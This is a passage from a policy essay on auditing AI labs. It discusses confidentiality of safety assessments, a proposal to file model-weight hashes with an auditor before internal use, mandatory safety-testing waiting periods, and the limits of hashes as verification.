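Confidentiality is the bigger obstacle. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted parts of the October assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers. The dates of finished tests would rarely do that, but rivals can infer how far ahead a lab is from the date its employees started using a strong new model. An auditor could withhold such dates for a year, or let researchers run their regressions on the full data and publish only the results.

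### Filing a model's fingerprint

One proposal would produce some of these records as a by-product. annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a lab should file a hash of a new model with an auditor before using the model internally. A hash is a short string calculated from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Changing any weight changes the string, and no one can recover the weights from the string, so the lab can identify a model without handing it over.

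Under this proposal, the lab takes a version of the model during training and sends its hash to the auditor. For a fixed number of days, the lab may use that version only for safety testing, though it can continue training. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to find. It would apply once any version in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency.

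The auditor would then have a dated list of versions. If employees could start using a model only after the auditor confirmed the wait, the list would also include the date internal use began. Anthropic needs much the same dates for the 14-day wait that Gould and Bostock modelled. But a hash doesn't record which tests the lab ran or waived, so the lab would have to file a test plan with the hash and mark any later changes.

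A filed hash also doesn't prove that customers get the version the lab tested. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) contrasts AI systems with operating systems, whose components have published hashes that anyone can check. For a chatbot, the auditor would have to calculate the hash on the lab's servers. Hidden instructions and safety filters are separate from the weights and would need hashes too. Even a harmless repair changes the hash, so someone has to decide when a repaired model is similar enough to keep its old test results.

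The minimum wait can hide the effect of competition. Suppose one lab would have tested for 3 days because a rival was close, and another for 9 because it was far ahead. Under a 10-day rule both wait 10 days, so their waiting times no longer differ. The rule may have made the first lab more careful, or the lab may still have stopped testing after 3 days and left the model idle for a week. An auditor could tell which by also logging the date of the last test.
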